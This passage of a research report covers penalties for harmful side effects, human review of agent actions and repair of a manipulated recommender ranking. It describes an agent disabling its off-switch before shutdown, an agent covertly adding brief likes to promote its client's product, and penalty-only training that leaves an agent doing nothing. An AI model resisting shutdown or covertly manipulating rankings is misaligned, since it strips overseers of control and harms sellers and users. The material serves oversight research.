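Delayed effects can also make the penalty far too small. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that disables its off-switch two steps before it would be shut down. Comparing only the next step gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that waited could still disable the switch one step later. Comparing the eventual outcomes gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, or 250 at their usual setting of 0.996. They therefore simulate several steps ahead. For a ranking, such a simulation needs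 a click model, and the effect of the brief likes ranges from 0 to 200 clicks across the plausible models.

#### Recent versions

Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it so that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, and its method penalises only negative effects.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's own abilities with scores from several evaluators, and apply the penalty while the agent is running. Each evaluator $q_i$ scores the proposed action $a$ and a cautious alternative $a_0$, and the penalty adds up the differences:

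$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

One evaluator could forecast the ranking, which would address the problem with the older measures. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also adjusts itself:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after an action, $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that tracks ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations, kept them close to the chosen rate and preserved the agent's game reward. But if harm appears hours later, the formula initially counts the action as harmless and lowers the penalty.

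A simpler approach is to penalise specific acts that software can recognise. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model on command-line tasks with and without a penalty for destructive commands. It committed 0.66 violations per task with the penalty and 3.71 without. Success rates were similar, at 10% and 12%, but too low to show how the penalty affects a capable agent. In a separate test, training with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero every time, because the safest policy was to do nothing.

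Software could check the rule "Do not like products sold by your own client" if it had a list of the client's products. The penalty should apply to adding the like, because penalising its removal would teach the agent to leave its mistakes in place.

### What can human reviewers catch?

An alarm that flags only one in every thousand removed likes will still flag about 2,500 a day on the platform in the storage example, nearly all of them honest corrections. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 83 hours a day, the work of about ten full-time reviewers.

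Freezing the records of 2,500 removals takes little effort, but reading them all would take people a lot of time. Reviewers should see only the removals where the item kept a higher position afterward and the seller's other products show the same pattern. Few honest people add and remove likes for ten products from one seller. This filter misses an agent that acts only once.

Even a short queue can tire reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, gather evidence that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and often accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong. They also cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent's plan to show what it would do. A reviewer of platform settings might similarly see that today's settings match yesterday's and assume that nothing happened in between.

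Prolonged reliance on automation can also erode the skills that reviewers need when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and building in pauses that make them think. An operator could plant a few cases with known problems in the queue to measure how many its reviewers miss.

An alert should also tell reviewers what changed after the action and whether the change lasted. "Like removed at 11:00" is easy to dismiss, but reviewers can assess "Item A rose to first place after this like and was still there nine hours after its removal." They also need the authority to act on the alert, for instance by pausing a training run before the model learns from the affected clicks.

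### Repairing the ranking

Repair starts with finding everything that depends on the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the steps for an agent's memory after a record is deleted: find every summary, stored copy and index built from it, invalidate them, remove the copies, and rebuild from the remaining records. A platform could do the same with the spam filter by discarding every label and list made under the temporary setting and recomputing them from the original posts. This works only if the platform kept the posts and recorded which version produced each label.

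The brief likes are harder to repair because there is nothing left to delete, and nobody can tell A's 200 extra clicks from the 400 that A would have received anyway. The platform could lower A's score from 700 to an estimated 500 and raise B's from 505 to 705. But if visitors chose A because it was more appealing, this correction would penalize A unfairly.

Putting B on top for an hour would help show whether the slot or A's appeal made the difference. A would draw about 40 clicks in the lower slot if only the slot mattered, and about 60 if only its appeal did. Chance typically shifts the count by about 5 clicks either way, so an hour is usually enough to tell these two cases apart. A mix of the two would take longer to identify.

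#### Removing the influence from a model

A model that has learned from the affected data needs retraining or machine unlearning. *ERASE* reports that, according to senior staff at European companies, data deletions reached their recommenders only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which could take a day. The datasets can be huge. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) cites the Dutch shop Bol, whose recommender serves over 13 million users and draws on 2.3 billion interactions.

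Unlearning can be much faster. In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it on recommenders that generate an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. They added fake users who promoted one item, then tried to remove those users' influence. They judged the results against a model retrained without the fake users, which put the item in the top ten for 0.072% of test cases on a dataset of beauty products.

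| Method, on beauty products | Distance from the retrained model's figure, in percentage points | Recommendation quality, as a share of the retrained model's |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.902 | 95.4% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 0.767 | 96.4% |
| Unlearning the fake data only | 0.072 | 2.2% |
| Unlearning plus training on genuine data | 0.106 | 95.9% |
| Lubitzsch and colleagues' method | 0.081 | 96.2% |

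The new method removed most of the promotion and kept the recommendations useful. However, a model that never recommended the item would be 0.072 points from the standard. The score of 0.081 therefore doesn't show that the item returned to the level it would have had without the fakes, and the model may now almost never recommend it. That would be unfair to a seller who had nothing to do with the fakes.

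Repair can also harm similar items, because their identifiers begin with the same pieces. In a more detailed test on the same dataset, unlearning plus training on genuine data kept overall quality at 97% of the retrained model's, but quality for similar items fell to 87%. The new method raised quality for similar items to 108%. On a dataset of toys, fine-tuning and three other methods left the promoted item's exposure further from the standard than no repair did.

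Lubitzsch and colleagues measured computing time in a separate test, in which a few users asked to remove their interactions with hair-loss products. Their method took 3.7 seconds on one processor, compared with nearly five hours (17,399 seconds) for retraining. Before removal, 14.9% of these users had a hair-loss product in their top ten. The share was 16.2% after retraining and 9.4% with their method. Only 12 to 14 users made requests in each run, so these percentages are imprecise.

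No removal method is reliable in every setting. When *ERASE* removed spam from one shopping dataset, the best of its methods matched the retrained model's quality, while the worst lost almost all of it. Several methods also got worse after repeated removals, which a platform would need to make.

In all these spam tests, the researchers also know exactly which interactions are fake, unlike a real investigator. The fakes make up about 1% of the data, which at Bol would be 23 million interactions. Ten brief likes would leave a much smaller direct trace. Most of their effect would come from the genuine clicks that followed, which the researchers don't try to remove in these tests.

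#### Compensating and informing people

Putting B back on top gives it the 60 clicks an hour it should have been getting all along, but doesn't restore the 200 clicks it already lost. To make those up, the platform would have to promote B somewhere else, which would take clicks from some other item. Paying B's seller for the lost sales might be simpler and fairer.

The platform could use the exposure log to identify the visitors who saw A in the top slot and send them a correction. This makes sense if A was dangerous or made false claims, although corrections often change beliefs only partly. If A was an ordinary product that ranked one place too high, a correction would mostly draw more attention to it.

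A notice would be more useful to B's seller, who may otherwise never learn why sales fell. Shi and DiFranzo argue that affected people need an identifier for the action, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to get a correction. Only one of their 63 documents clearly described how someone could challenge an action.

Some effects are beyond the platform's control. It can't recall copies of a page that others have downloaded, or make people forget what they read. It could undo the follows that users made while a setting was on, but those users may now want to keep them, and removing them without asking would interfere again with what people see.
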